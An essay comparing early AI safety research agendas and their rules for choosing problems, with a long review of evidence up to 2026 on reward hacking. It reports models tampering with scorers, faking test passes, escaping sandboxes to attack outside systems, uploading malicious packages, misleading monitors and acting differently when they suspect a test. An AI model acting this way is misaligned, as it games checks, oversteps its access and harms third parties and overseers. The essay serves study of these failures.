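# How AI safety research agendas choose which problems to start from

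## Three research agendas and two rules for choosing where to start

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious unintended harm. Much of it concerns systems more capable than any that exist, so researchers have to choose which problems they can usefully work on in advance. A research agenda is a published list of open problems with an argument for working on them first. Between December 2014 and July 2016, two groups of researchers published three agendas for the safety of advanced AI. The groups shared many worries and some ideas, but they proposed starting with different problems.

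One group worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety research, MIRI spent several years mainly explaining the problem to the public, then took its present name in 2013 and turned to technical research. The other group consisted of machine learning researchers at Google Brain (Google's deep learning team), OpenAI, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley.

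Both were writing at a turning point for research on the long-term risks of AI. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, describe this research as largely theoretical before 2014. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), whose title refers to an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, then drew in people and money. So did the success, from 2012 onward, of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data. Deep learning also gave safety researchers something to experiment on.

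All three agendas use a few terms from machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program gets better at a task by adjusting itself to data, without a programmer writing out the rules. An objective function is the measure by which designers score the program. In an interview published by Conn (2016) in *Transcript*, Dario Amodei, who had just moved from Google Brain to OpenAI, gave as examples the word error rate of a speech recogniser and the probability that a Go-playing system wins. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and learns to act in ways that bring more reward.

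### The three documents

MIRI introduced the first agenda, "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", on 23 December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. In July 2016 MIRI retitled it *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* to distinguish it from a newer programme, and it is now known as the agent foundations agenda. In it, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set three challenges: to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, to specify beneficial goals formally, and to make sure the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their inevitable early mistakes. They helped establish the term "alignment", which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its operators or humanity intend.

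Highly reliable agent design, which addresses the first challenge, takes up the largest part of the document and has four topics. *Realistic world-models* concerns agents that learn about, and pursue goals in, a world that contains them. *Decision theory* concerns what makes one available action the best. This is difficult when, for example, a deterministic program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. The two must make the same move, yet standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends defection. A reasoner faces *logical uncertainty* when, for example, it knows exactly how a complicated machine works but lacks the time to compute which of two chutes a ball will drop from. *Vingean reflection*, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, concerns how an agent could have grounds to trust a successor smarter than itself, whose actions it cannot predict.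 Shorter parts of the agenda cover error tolerance, including corrigibility (an agent's openness to correction and shutdown), and learning human values.

The second agenda came out in June 2016. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design. Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. They illustrated their five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

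- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because the direct route is faster.
- **Reward hacking:** the robot scores well on its stated objective in a way that defeats the purpose. If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it may disable its vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot should throw out sweet wrappers and put aside stray phones, but it cannot stop to ask somebody about every object.
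- **Safe exploration:** trying new mopping strategies is useful, and putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet is not.
- **Robustness to distributional shift:** habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective function. Scalable oversight becomes a problem when the right objective takes too many resources to check often, and the remaining two problems arise during learning. Amodei and colleagues also proposed experiments, including one for side effects in which an agent must move a block through a toy room full of vases. The layout is random each time, and the experiment tests whether the agent can learn to avoid breaking the vases without being told to.

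MIRI's second agenda, the machine-learning alignment agenda, followed in July 2016. MIRI (2016) had announced the programme in May with a conditional question: what if techniques like those of current machine learning turn out to be enough for artificial general intelligence, a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks? About half of the research team's time was to go to it. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, chose eight problems. Three of them reduce the system's autonomy, in that it defers to people, imitates them or lets them check its work:

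- **Inductive ambiguity identification:** noticing when the training data leave a question open.
- **Robust human imitation:** copying how people carry out difficult tasks.
- **Informed oversight:** helping an overseer to assess what the system has done.

The other five leave the system to act on its own:

- **Generalizable environmental goals:** aiming at states of the world instead of sensor readings.
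- **Conservative concepts:** keeping clear of strange borderline cases.
- **Impact measures:** penalising large side effects.
- **Mild optimization:** stopping when the result is good enough.
- **Averting instrumental incentives:** removing the default reasons to deceive operators or compete for resources.

The two groups were in contact throughout. MIRI credited Christiano, who co-wrote the concrete problems agenda, with seeding many of the initial ideas for its new programme, and thanked Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt for discussions. Amodei and colleagues in turn thanked Jessica Taylor, the July agenda's first author.

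### The two rules

MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the July agenda, turned these lists into a disagreement about method. The least-understood rule, which it attributes to the agent foundations agenda, is to "start with the least well-understood long-term AI safety problems", because these probably need the most work and are the most likely to change the overall picture. The applicability rule, which it attributes to the concrete problems agenda, is to prefer "the long-term AI safety problems that are most applicable to systems today", because these connect most easily to what AI researchers already do.

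Both formulations are MIRI's. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes its choice slightly differently, as problems "ready for experimentation today" and relevant to the most advanced systems. In the interview that Conn published, Amodei emphasized the feedback that experiments give, whereas MIRI's wording mentions only the tie to existing research. MIRI applied the least-understood rule to its own agenda only in retrospect, and tentatively, saying in the announcement that the agenda "can be said to follow" the principle. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein had listed tractability among their criteria, by which they meant that a problem is concrete and admits immediate progress. Both groups therefore wanted problems on which they could make progress at once, and the least-understood rule never meant starting with whatever looked most hopeless. The groups differed over whether progress meant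 a theorem or an experimental result.

Both rules include the word "long-term", though readers easily miss it in the second. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) presented the five problems to Google's readers as "forward thinking, long-term research questions", minor at the time but important for future systems. Amodei, in the same interview, placed the paper in a "middle space" between the existing technical literature and speculation about the far future. He accepted that the extreme scenarios might one day occur, hoped that work on present systems would shed light on them, and called his difference with the people who studied them "more tactical". The two groups had similar views about which future matters, although he and his coauthors also expected the work to help prevent short-term accidents.

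MIRI gave no third rule for its machine-learning agenda, but described it as less tied to present-day systems than the concrete problems and closer to machine learning than agent foundations. Taylor and colleagues wrote that they preferred broader, less explored topics to ones where they could build on existing programmes. The agenda therefore leans towards the rule of starting with what is least understood, although its subject is machine learning.

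### Three questions inside "near-term versus long-term"

People often describe disputes of this kind as near-term against long-term. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) showed that this phrase combines several distinctions, and they separated four: which capabilities an issue concerns, when its impacts fall, how certain or speculative it is, and how extreme its impacts are. They give an example of the resulting confusion, in which the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with survey data showing that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, and Dafoe and Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed it was close. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) still treats the split between AI safety and AI ethics as often a proxy for present-day harms against long-term risks, while *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety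 and Ethics Research* (2025) points out that the two fields' technical work overlaps in places, for instance where scalable oversight and accountability both deal with human supervision of complex systems.

The choice between the two rules depends mostly on three questions: when the harm would occur, whether researchers can test the problem on current systems, and how well they understand it. The second question differs slightly from Prunkl and Whittlestone's question about capabilities. The difference is important because a problem can matter mainly for advanced systems and still appear in simple ones. Here are three problems as they stood in 2016.

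| Problem | When would the harm occur? | Testable on the systems of 2016? | How well understood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased lending decisions | Already occurring | Yes, on the systems in use | Fairly well |
| Reward hacking | Small then, larger with more capable and autonomous systems | Yes, in games and simulations | In part: many examples, no general remedy |
| Reasoning by an agent embedded in its world | With smarter-than-human systems | Hardly at all | Poorly: no satisfactory formal statement |

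A lending model that rejects applicants from one group more often than equally creditworthy applicants from another causes harm now, and an auditor can measure that harm by comparing decisions. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite algorithmic bias as a near-term issue and call such issues fairly well understood, though they add that injustices from present systems could have very long-lasting effects. Amodei and colleagues listed fairness as a related problem rather than one of their five. They would probably have included it if their rule had simply been to start with present-day harm.

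Reward hacking is the problem that fits the division between "near-term" and "long-term" least well. In 2016, learning agents were already exploiting glitches to win video games, which caused little harm. Amodei and colleagues expected the problem to grow as agents gained more complicated rewards and acted over longer periods. Researchers could therefore already run experiments on a problem whose serious harms lay in the future.

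An embedded agent runs on hardware inside the world it models, as any real AI system does. Ray Solomonoff's idealised account of learning, from 1964, instead treats the agent as separate from its environment and connected to it by a single channel. The agent sees one bit per turn and predicts the next. The candidate environments are all those that a computer program could generate, simpler ones count as more probable, and the agent is scored on how well it predicts. For an embedded agent, every candidate world has to contain the agent itself. Soares and Fallenstein could not say which worlds that leaves, which of them should count as simpler, or how to score the agent. Without those answers, it is hard to say what an experiment on the general problem would measure.

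These placements depend on how one states the problem. The concrete problems agenda also lists "environmental embedding" as one source of reward hacking, because some sensor or set of transistors has to compute the reward, and an agent able to act broadly enough could tamper with it. When the problem is stated that way, researchers can build a test for part of the embedded-agent problem. Both agendas also cite an evolutionary algorithm that was meant to produce an oscillator and instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. Amodei and colleagues treat this as an example of reward hacking, while Soares and Fallenstein use it to show why testing cannot replace a formal understanding of what a system will do.

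### Where the lists overlap

MIRI included in its July announcement a chart that matches topics across the three agendas. An equals sign marks two names for one concept, and a tilde marks a similarity, sometimes a very rough one. Rearranged by agenda, it looks like this:

| Agent foundations | Concrete problems | Machine-learning alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | ~ Reward hacking | ~ Generalizable environmental goals |
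| Ambiguity identification | ~ Distributional shift | = Inductive ambiguity identification |
| Domesticity (low impact) | ~ Negative side effects | = Impact measures |
| – | Scalable oversight | ~ Informed oversight |
| Decision theory, logical uncertainty, Vingean reflection | – | – |
| – | Safe exploration | – |
| – | – | Human imitation, conservative concepts, mild optimization, averting instrumental incentives |

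The second row shows how the three agendas approach the same difficulty from different starting points. Soares and Fallenstein imagined an agent that learns human values from scenes of happy people labelled "good" and then builds simple animatronic figures that mimic happiness. They wanted a system that would notice what the examples leave open and ask about it. Taylor and colleagues retold what they call a parable about a neural network that seemed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones but had learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. Only Amodei and colleagues proposed a project that a graduate student could have started right away: training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and testing whether it could report its own uncertainty on noisy or accented speech.

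All five concrete problems except safe exploration have a counterpart in MIRI's machine-learning agenda. The last row of the table makes that agenda look more isolated than it was, since Taylor and colleagues treat corrigibility, a topic from 2014, as part of averting instrumental incentives. The main gap is in the fifth row, where neither of the 2016 lists has a counterpart for decision theory, logical uncertainty or Vingean reflection, three of the four topics in highly reliable agent design. The two rules disagree mostly about whether to start with those three topics.

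*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), an outside comparison, supports this. It groups MIRI's second agenda with the concrete problems as attempts to bring "lofty" problems down to machine learning, and leaves the 2014 agenda on its own as the one about mathematical foundations. It sorts some of the shared problems differently, placing both reward hacking and side effects under value specification, whereas MIRI's chart puts reward hacking under reliability and side effects under tolerance of error. The correspondences are therefore partly a matter of judgement, as MIRI acknowledged by using tildes.

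## The case for starting with problems that current systems can test

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) deliberately uses a cleaning robot as its example. Much of the public discussion of AI accidents at the time concerned superintelligent agents with the wrong goals. The paper argues that such scenarios aren't needed to discuss accidents productively and can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". A robot that knocks over a vase to save a few seconds has the same fault as many imagined superintelligences, because its objective leaves out most of what its designers care about. But researchers can ask exact questions about the robot, such as what earns it reward and how a programmer could penalise breaking the vase without listing every breakable object in the building.

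The robot belongs to a longer argument for the applicability rule. Its supporters did not number their premises, but the argument needs four:

1. Serious long-term failures have present-day versions.
2. Experiments correct mistakes that speculation leaves standing.
3. Familiar problems draw in existing researchers.
4. Lessons from current systems carry over to more capable ones.

Without present-day versions of serious failures, researchers would have nothing to test. If the lessons from those tests did not carry over to future systems, the research might still make current products safer but would do little about long-term problems. The premises about experiments and recruitment explain why this approach should bring results sooner than theory alone. Reward hacking is the best test of the argument, because researchers now have ten years of evidence about it.

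### Reward hacking, from a boat race to real break-ins

Amodei expected serious failures to have present-day versions because, when he tried to work out what someone like Bostrom was worried about, he arrived at the problems in his own paper, but in a system more powerful than people. He thought this was clearest for side effects and reward hacking. He explained this in the interview that Conn published, which is also available as a recording, the Future of Life Institute's *Concrete Problems In AI Safety With Dario Amodei And Seth Baum*.

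A well-known early case of reward hacking came from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. OpenAI trained an agent to maximise its score, which rose whenever the boat hit a target along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the agent circled in a lagoon and hit the same targets each time they reappeared.

Amodei and colleagues looked for general causes of such cases, rather than treating them as unrelated mistakes that more careful designers would avoid. A robot may see only part of its surroundings, so closing its eyes looks the same to it as a clean office. A measure may stop tracking success once an agent is rewarded for it. Bleach use, for example, may indicate how much a robot has cleaned, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain. Larger programs also contain more bugs that an agent can exploit. Finally, an agent may tamper with whatever computes its reward, which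 Amodei and colleagues thought would be particularly hard to avoid.

By 2025 such tampering had appeared in ordinary programming tests. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a task that asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scorer compared the program's output with a correct answer it had already computed. The model wrote code that searched the running test for that answer and returned it. The code also disabled a step that the timer relied on, so the program seemed to take almost no time. In another task, o3 redefined what "equal" meant so that every comparison with the right answer came out as a match. In a third, it replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

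How often models cheated depended heavily on the task. o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one of METR's two test suites, and more than 43 times as often on the other. On one task in the second suite, it eventually cheated in every run. METR suspected that o3 cheated more on the second suite because it could read the whole scoring function. People who took the same tests had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knew of only one case of a person cheating the way the models did. Palisade Research found higher rates when it told models to beat a chess engine far too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs and won none fairly, while the older o1-preview attempted to tamper in 36% of its runs.

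METR considered the cheating it saw in 2025 fairly benign, since the code usually failed in obvious ways and the model openly described what it was doing. The harm grew within about a year. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, recounts how OpenAI agents on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. The failure had the same structure as the boat race, but it harmed a company that had no part in the test. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of which combined overreach with deception.

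A critic could reply that the resemblance is superficial, because the old failure came from ignorance and the new one does not. The CoastRunners agent had no concept of a race, so it could not have recognized that it was cheating. The newer models can describe what their users want. When METR showed o3 one of its own cheating plans and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten.

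The two cases differ, but they share a cause in training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever brings a high score, whether or not the system can represent what its designers wanted. Amodei and colleagues had already identified this cause, writing that for the agent an exploitable bug is "simply how the environment works". The early examples therefore showed correctly where the pressure to cheat comes from, but were a poor guide to what a system would understand about its own cheating.

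One success also doesn't show that the premise holds in general. The 2016 team looked for problems that were ready for experiments, so every problem on its list necessarily had a present-day version. The list therefore isn't evidence that all serious failures have one.

### What experiments have corrected

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Amodei described research as a loop in which a researcher suspects that a system has some problem, tests the system, finds that it has one part of the problem but not another, and tries again. Amodei thought science in general had gained a great deal from working this way.

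Reward hacking provides a good example of a mistaken expectation that current systems can test, one that Amodei partly held. He told the interviewers that machine learning systems were literal-minded, like a genie who grants exactly the wish spoken, and hoped that future systems would have more common sense. One could naturally conclude that reward hacking would fade as models came to understand people better. METR tested something close to this by adding four different instructions to a task on which o3 often cheated, and running each version 20 times. Telling the model to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the work as help for scientists, with real-world consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs. METR warned that this scenario was contrived and that the model could probably tell.

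A later experiment showed that instructions can reduce cheating, though it took testing to discover how their effects vary. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and had all 1,518 runs audited individually. Under the strictest set, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and in four cases the warning increased cheating. The kind of cheating also shifted from looking up solutions on the web towards probing the equipment that ran the test.

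In 2026, Anthropic had to revise its account of why Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open. In its first report, on 30 July, Anthropic attributed the attacks to the models' belief that everything they could reach was part of a simulation, which they had stated repeatedly in their written reasoning. Its researchers then restarted one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

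Experiments introduce their own errors, especially when the result depends on how well someone can detect the behaviour. NIST, the US standards agency, looked for models that had solved the 40 tasks of Cybench, a hacking benchmark, by finding the solution online. It found three cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models it checked. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of all passes without a warning. That count covered newer models and used a wider definition of cheating, so the two results do not contradict each other, but anyone who relied on NIST's would have thought the problem negligible. METR compared its two detection methods on an older Claude model and found that each missed cases the other caught.

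Researchers found these errors by running more experiments, so the errors are not a reason to prefer speculation. Mathematical arguments can also contain errors that go unnoticed. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a supposed proof of the four colour theorem that passed peer review and stood for years before someone noticed the flaw. However, the experimental loop that Amodei described works only if someone can detect the failure and the damage is small enough to allow another attempt.

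### Familiar problems and the streetlight

OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), which announced the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, acknowledged that many machine learning researchers had wondered how much safety research was possible at the time. The paper gave them a list of problems described in terms they already used. Developers were already building some of these problems into OpenAI Gym, a set of practice environments for reinforcement learning. Amodei said in the Future of Life Institute interview that useful earlier work existed but was scattered across parts of the literature that rarely referred to one another. He believed that sceptics of long-term risk objected mostly to its vagueness, and he wanted problems on which a researcher "could actually sit down and write a paper".

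Five years later Schulman and Steinhardt, who had both worked on the 2016 paper, restated the rule with Dan Hendrycks and Nicholas Carlini. They listed four problems "ready for research": robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety, which means using machine learning to address risks in how people handle AI systems, such as cyberattacks. They gave a new reason for starting early, citing an estimate from a report for the US Department of Defense that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. They also added the condition that researchers should concentrate on cases where greater capability is likely to reduce safety, or where the problem will otherwise get harder within the decade.

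That condition answers an objection that the 2016 paper left open. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has criticised the field for the "streetlight" effect, named after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a lamp because the light is better there. Familiar problems attract people partly because they come with datasets, scores and a publishable result, none of which shows that the problem matters. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Amodei hoped that the normal dynamics of research would spread people sensibly, since interesting results draw in newcomers and crowded topics lose them. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, raised a similar worry to Wentworth's, replying that in his experience researchers do not always go where the need is greatest and that too many can crowd into one popular area.

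Hendrycks and colleagues describe a case that supports Baum's argument. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to withstand inputs crafted to fool it. Much of the research on it assumes that the attacker may change an image only slightly, within a fixed mathematical limit. The limit makes it easy to score and compare defences. But a malware writer does not care whether a file looks almost identical to a harmless one, so long as it gets past the detector. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that simplified problems help progress, but that researchers should avoid concentrating too heavily on any one of them.

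The objection also applies to the evidence on reward hacking. Most of it comes from programming tasks and hacking exercises with definite right answers, where a reviewer who reads the record can usually establish what happened. Yet METR thought the most likely direct damage would be to automated research on AI alignment. Alignment research lacks the firm measures of progress available in building AI, such as how fast a program runs, so models that cheat could hold back safety research while the development of more capable AI continued. The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar view in July 2026 in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which identifies domains where success is hard to verify as especially dangerous and gives safety and security research as an example.

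Supporters of the rule can answer that it never recommended choosing whatever is easiest to measure. It applies to problems that matter in the long term, and the 2016 list included scalable oversight, which is difficult because a system's work is hard to check. This is a fair defence of the rule as written, but it is less persuasive as a prediction of what a large field will do, because researchers have to judge whether a problem matters in the long term, while anyone can see a good benchmark score.

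Commercial incentives add to the bias towards problems that are easy to see. METR pointed out that cheating by AI models annoys customers, so developers already have a reason to remove it, especially where customers notice it. An outside safety researcher who works on the same visible cases may add little, and would probably do more good on cases that neither customers nor benchmarks reveal. Recruiting people through familiar problems enlarges the field, but someone still has to direct some of those researchers towards unfamiliar ones.

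### Did the early research produce remedies?

Amodei and colleagues suggested ten ways to counter reward hacking, which they called preliminary, and wrote that a full solution "seems very difficult". Several have rough counterparts in later practice, although it would be hard to show that their paper inspired the later work.

| Proposal in 2016 | Rough counterpart since | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Careful engineering of the reward and its surroundings | Fixing the scoring code when someone finds an exploit; cutting test environments off from the internet | Stops known exploits, but Anthropic found exercises that a misconfiguration had left online |
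| A second agent that actively checks the reward | A language model that reads records of the work and flags cheating | Finds many cases, but METR warns that penalising what it flags can teach subtler cheating |
| Trip wires, meaning planted weaknesses that the designers watch | Exercises with no permitted solution | Show which models leave the permitted scope, unless the model recognises the exercise |
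| A cap on the reward | Scores with a fixed maximum | No help when a model rewrites the scorer to award the maximum |

The 2016 team foresaw the difficulty with the second agent, writing that the checking agent would have to be more powerful, in a somewhat subtle sense, than the agent it checked. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed its most serious incident, because Claude Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. METR considers it safer to use a monitor to find the loophole and then close it, without punishing the model for what the monitor found. This takes more work and does not address cases that no monitor detects.

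AISI learned by accident how a trip wire works. It had set up one hacking exercise incorrectly, leaving it with no legitimate solution. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. AISI reported no damage but thought the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

By the end of 2026, some models cheated much less than others. In December, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. For 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios cover 11 environments and each variant runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the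 agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in shared file storage. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The samples are small, and Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so the order of the leading models means little. But the gap between the lowest and highest rates is far too wide to be chance, which shows that developers can greatly reduce this behaviour, at least on tests of this kind.

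It is less clear what the successful developers did differently. In July 2026, AISI counted attempts to cheat in its hacking exercises and found that all five models it tested had tried. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). They did not rise or fall consistently with capability, and AISI inferred that the details of each model's training matter a good deal. Anthropic formed a similar hypothesis about a related fault, its models' tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing the task. This tendency had declined in its recent models, and in a separate test, adding more exercises in good behaviour to reinforcement learning reduced it further.

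The 2016 research named the problem and sorted its causes in a way that still fits, but it did not supply the remedy. The improvements seem to have come from later trial and error inside the companies, on models that were already cheating. This supports the experimental method more than it supports the idea that working on simple agents in 2016 gave anyone a long head start.

### Whether the lessons carry over

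People now commonly infer large failures from small ones. Cawley (2026) did so in the headline of a news report, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Researchers have tested one version of the claim directly, by checking whether a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks also becomes worse in other respects.

Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* by MacDiarmid and colleagues, found that reward hacking can lead to emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces quite different kinds. Betley and colleagues had earlier trained models on examples of insecure code, and the models then gave malicious advice and asserted that humans should be enslaved. The Anthropic team combined training on synthetic documents with reinforcement learning in coding environments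 that the company actually used. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes the wider misalignment in that study as strong and consistent.

Later results make the link look conditional. Three researchers at AISI, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), followed up the study outside Anthropic's own environments and reported a more modest finding, as the title *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* suggests. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports an experiment that left out the artificial documents. The model learned to cheat and sometimes found new ways of cheating in unfamiliar environments, but it did not become broadly misaligned. It did little more than seek success where that was fairly easy. According to Faisal, another Anthropic study, from August 2026, again found that models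 which had learned to cheat went on to more serious misbehaviour.

The artificial documents may explain part of the difference, since they can shape what a model associates with cheating before it cheats. Whatever the explanation, predicting how a model will behave elsewhere requires knowing how it learned to reward hack, not just how often it does so.

An AI system can keep an old weakness as it becomes more capable. In the talk *AGI Safety*, Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR AI described an attack on KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player. If an opponent encircles a ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones, the program does not respond to the threat until it is too late. One of Gleave's colleagues won a game this way. An automated attacker won 72% of its games even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which is about as many as anyone could practically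 allow. A researcher who had studied such weaknesses in weak Go programs would have learned something that also applies to very strong ones.

The most serious objection to this argument is that the decisive failures may be different in kind from those in current systems. Nate Soares, who co-wrote MIRI's 2014 agenda, reviewed a range of research plans in 2022 and argued that they missed the hard parts of the problem. He expected that at some point a system's abilities would extend far beyond the situations it was trained in, and that its trained good behaviour would not extend as far. Methods perfected on weaker systems would then fail when they were needed. A system able to resist correction might also prevent anyone from running another experiment. Amodei and colleagues had written that developers could correct reward hacking in the simple systems of their time "without too much harm" as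 they went along, but Soares's objection concerns what happens when that is no longer true.

The evidence up to 2026 does not settle this, though it narrows the disagreement. AISI found no clear trend in the rate of cheating, so cheating has not so far jumped at some threshold of capability. But AISI also noted that the consequences could grow even if the rate stayed the same, because a more capable model can find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect. Some dangers have also appeared that no agent of 2016 could have posed. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside the leading AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge. Experiments on boat-racing agents could not have revealed how a rogue deployment would arise.

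Anthropic's incidents partly support both sides. The company judged that the models had shown no new kind of misalignment. Its reports on earlier models had already described milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning, much as the argument for studying present-day versions of a problem would predict. But its pre-release tests did not show how severe the behaviour could become. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. No earlier test had combined mixed signs about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

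Models can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues warned that a sufficiently capable agent might "see through" a trip wire, avoid it, and do less obvious harm elsewhere. A low rate of cheating on a benchmark could therefore mean that the model rarely cheats, or only that it rarely cheats when it recognises a benchmark, and the published rates cannot distinguish the two. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models cannot learn the answers from training data, but a model could still notice that the situation looks like a test. METR said in 2025 that if blatant cheating ever disappeared, researchers would need to look more carefully before they believed it.

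At Anthropic, models made the opposite mistake and did harm in the real world while stating that they were in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 also seemed to adjust its account of itself to its audience. It admitted possible harm more readily when Anthropic's researchers said that no outside observer would see the answer. The researchers then built a simulated copy of the incident to test newer models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did harmful things in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated. This time they were right, so the test could not show what they would have done if they had believed it was real.

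Anthropic said that building tests that give a representative picture of a model's behaviour in use is an open research problem. Its most informative method was to restart Claude Mythos 5 from points in the record of the real attack, where the evidence that the situation was real was genuine. Researchers can use that method only after a real incident, and only if they still have the record and control of the model. Soares objects that they cannot count on having either.

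## The case for starting with the least understood problems

The case for starting with the least understood problems rests on the same worry, that people may not get a second chance to correct an advanced system. Its designers would then need good reasons to trust the system before switching it on, and passing a set of tests might not be enough. MIRI argued that such reasons depend on theory nobody had yet worked out, and that researchers should start with the gaps in that theory.

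The argument has three premises:

1. Poorly understood problems need the most time.
2. Progress on them is the most likely to change how researchers see the other problems.
3. Until researchers solve them, nobody can justify a claim that an advanced system is safe.

Soares defended the first premise in a 2016 post for MIRI's donors. He wrote that smarter-than-human AI could be 15 years away or 150, and that progress would probably speed up near the end, leaving little time to change research direction. Work that takes decades would therefore have to start before anyone knows what the finished systems look like. Probability theory shows how long such work can take. Mathematicians and philosophers ran into paradoxes about chance for hundreds of years before Andrey Kolmogorov gave the subject firm foundations in the twentieth century.

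However, the problems that need the most time are also the ones researchers are least likely to finish. Soares set MIRI what he called a very ambitious benchmark for 2020, a "fully naturalized AIXI". AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent that learns about any computable environment and acts to get the most reward. A naturalized version would be part of the world it reasons about. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, Rice and Manheim (2022) still treated the possibility of finding a precise theory of rational agents as a matter of dispute.

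The second premise rests on how the problems depend on one another. Soares and Fallenstein thought a theory of logical uncertainty was necessary for two of their other topics. These were the learning problem of an agent embedded in its world, and counterfactual reasoning, which means working out what would happen if a program did something it will not do. A result on logical uncertainty could therefore change how researchers approach all three.

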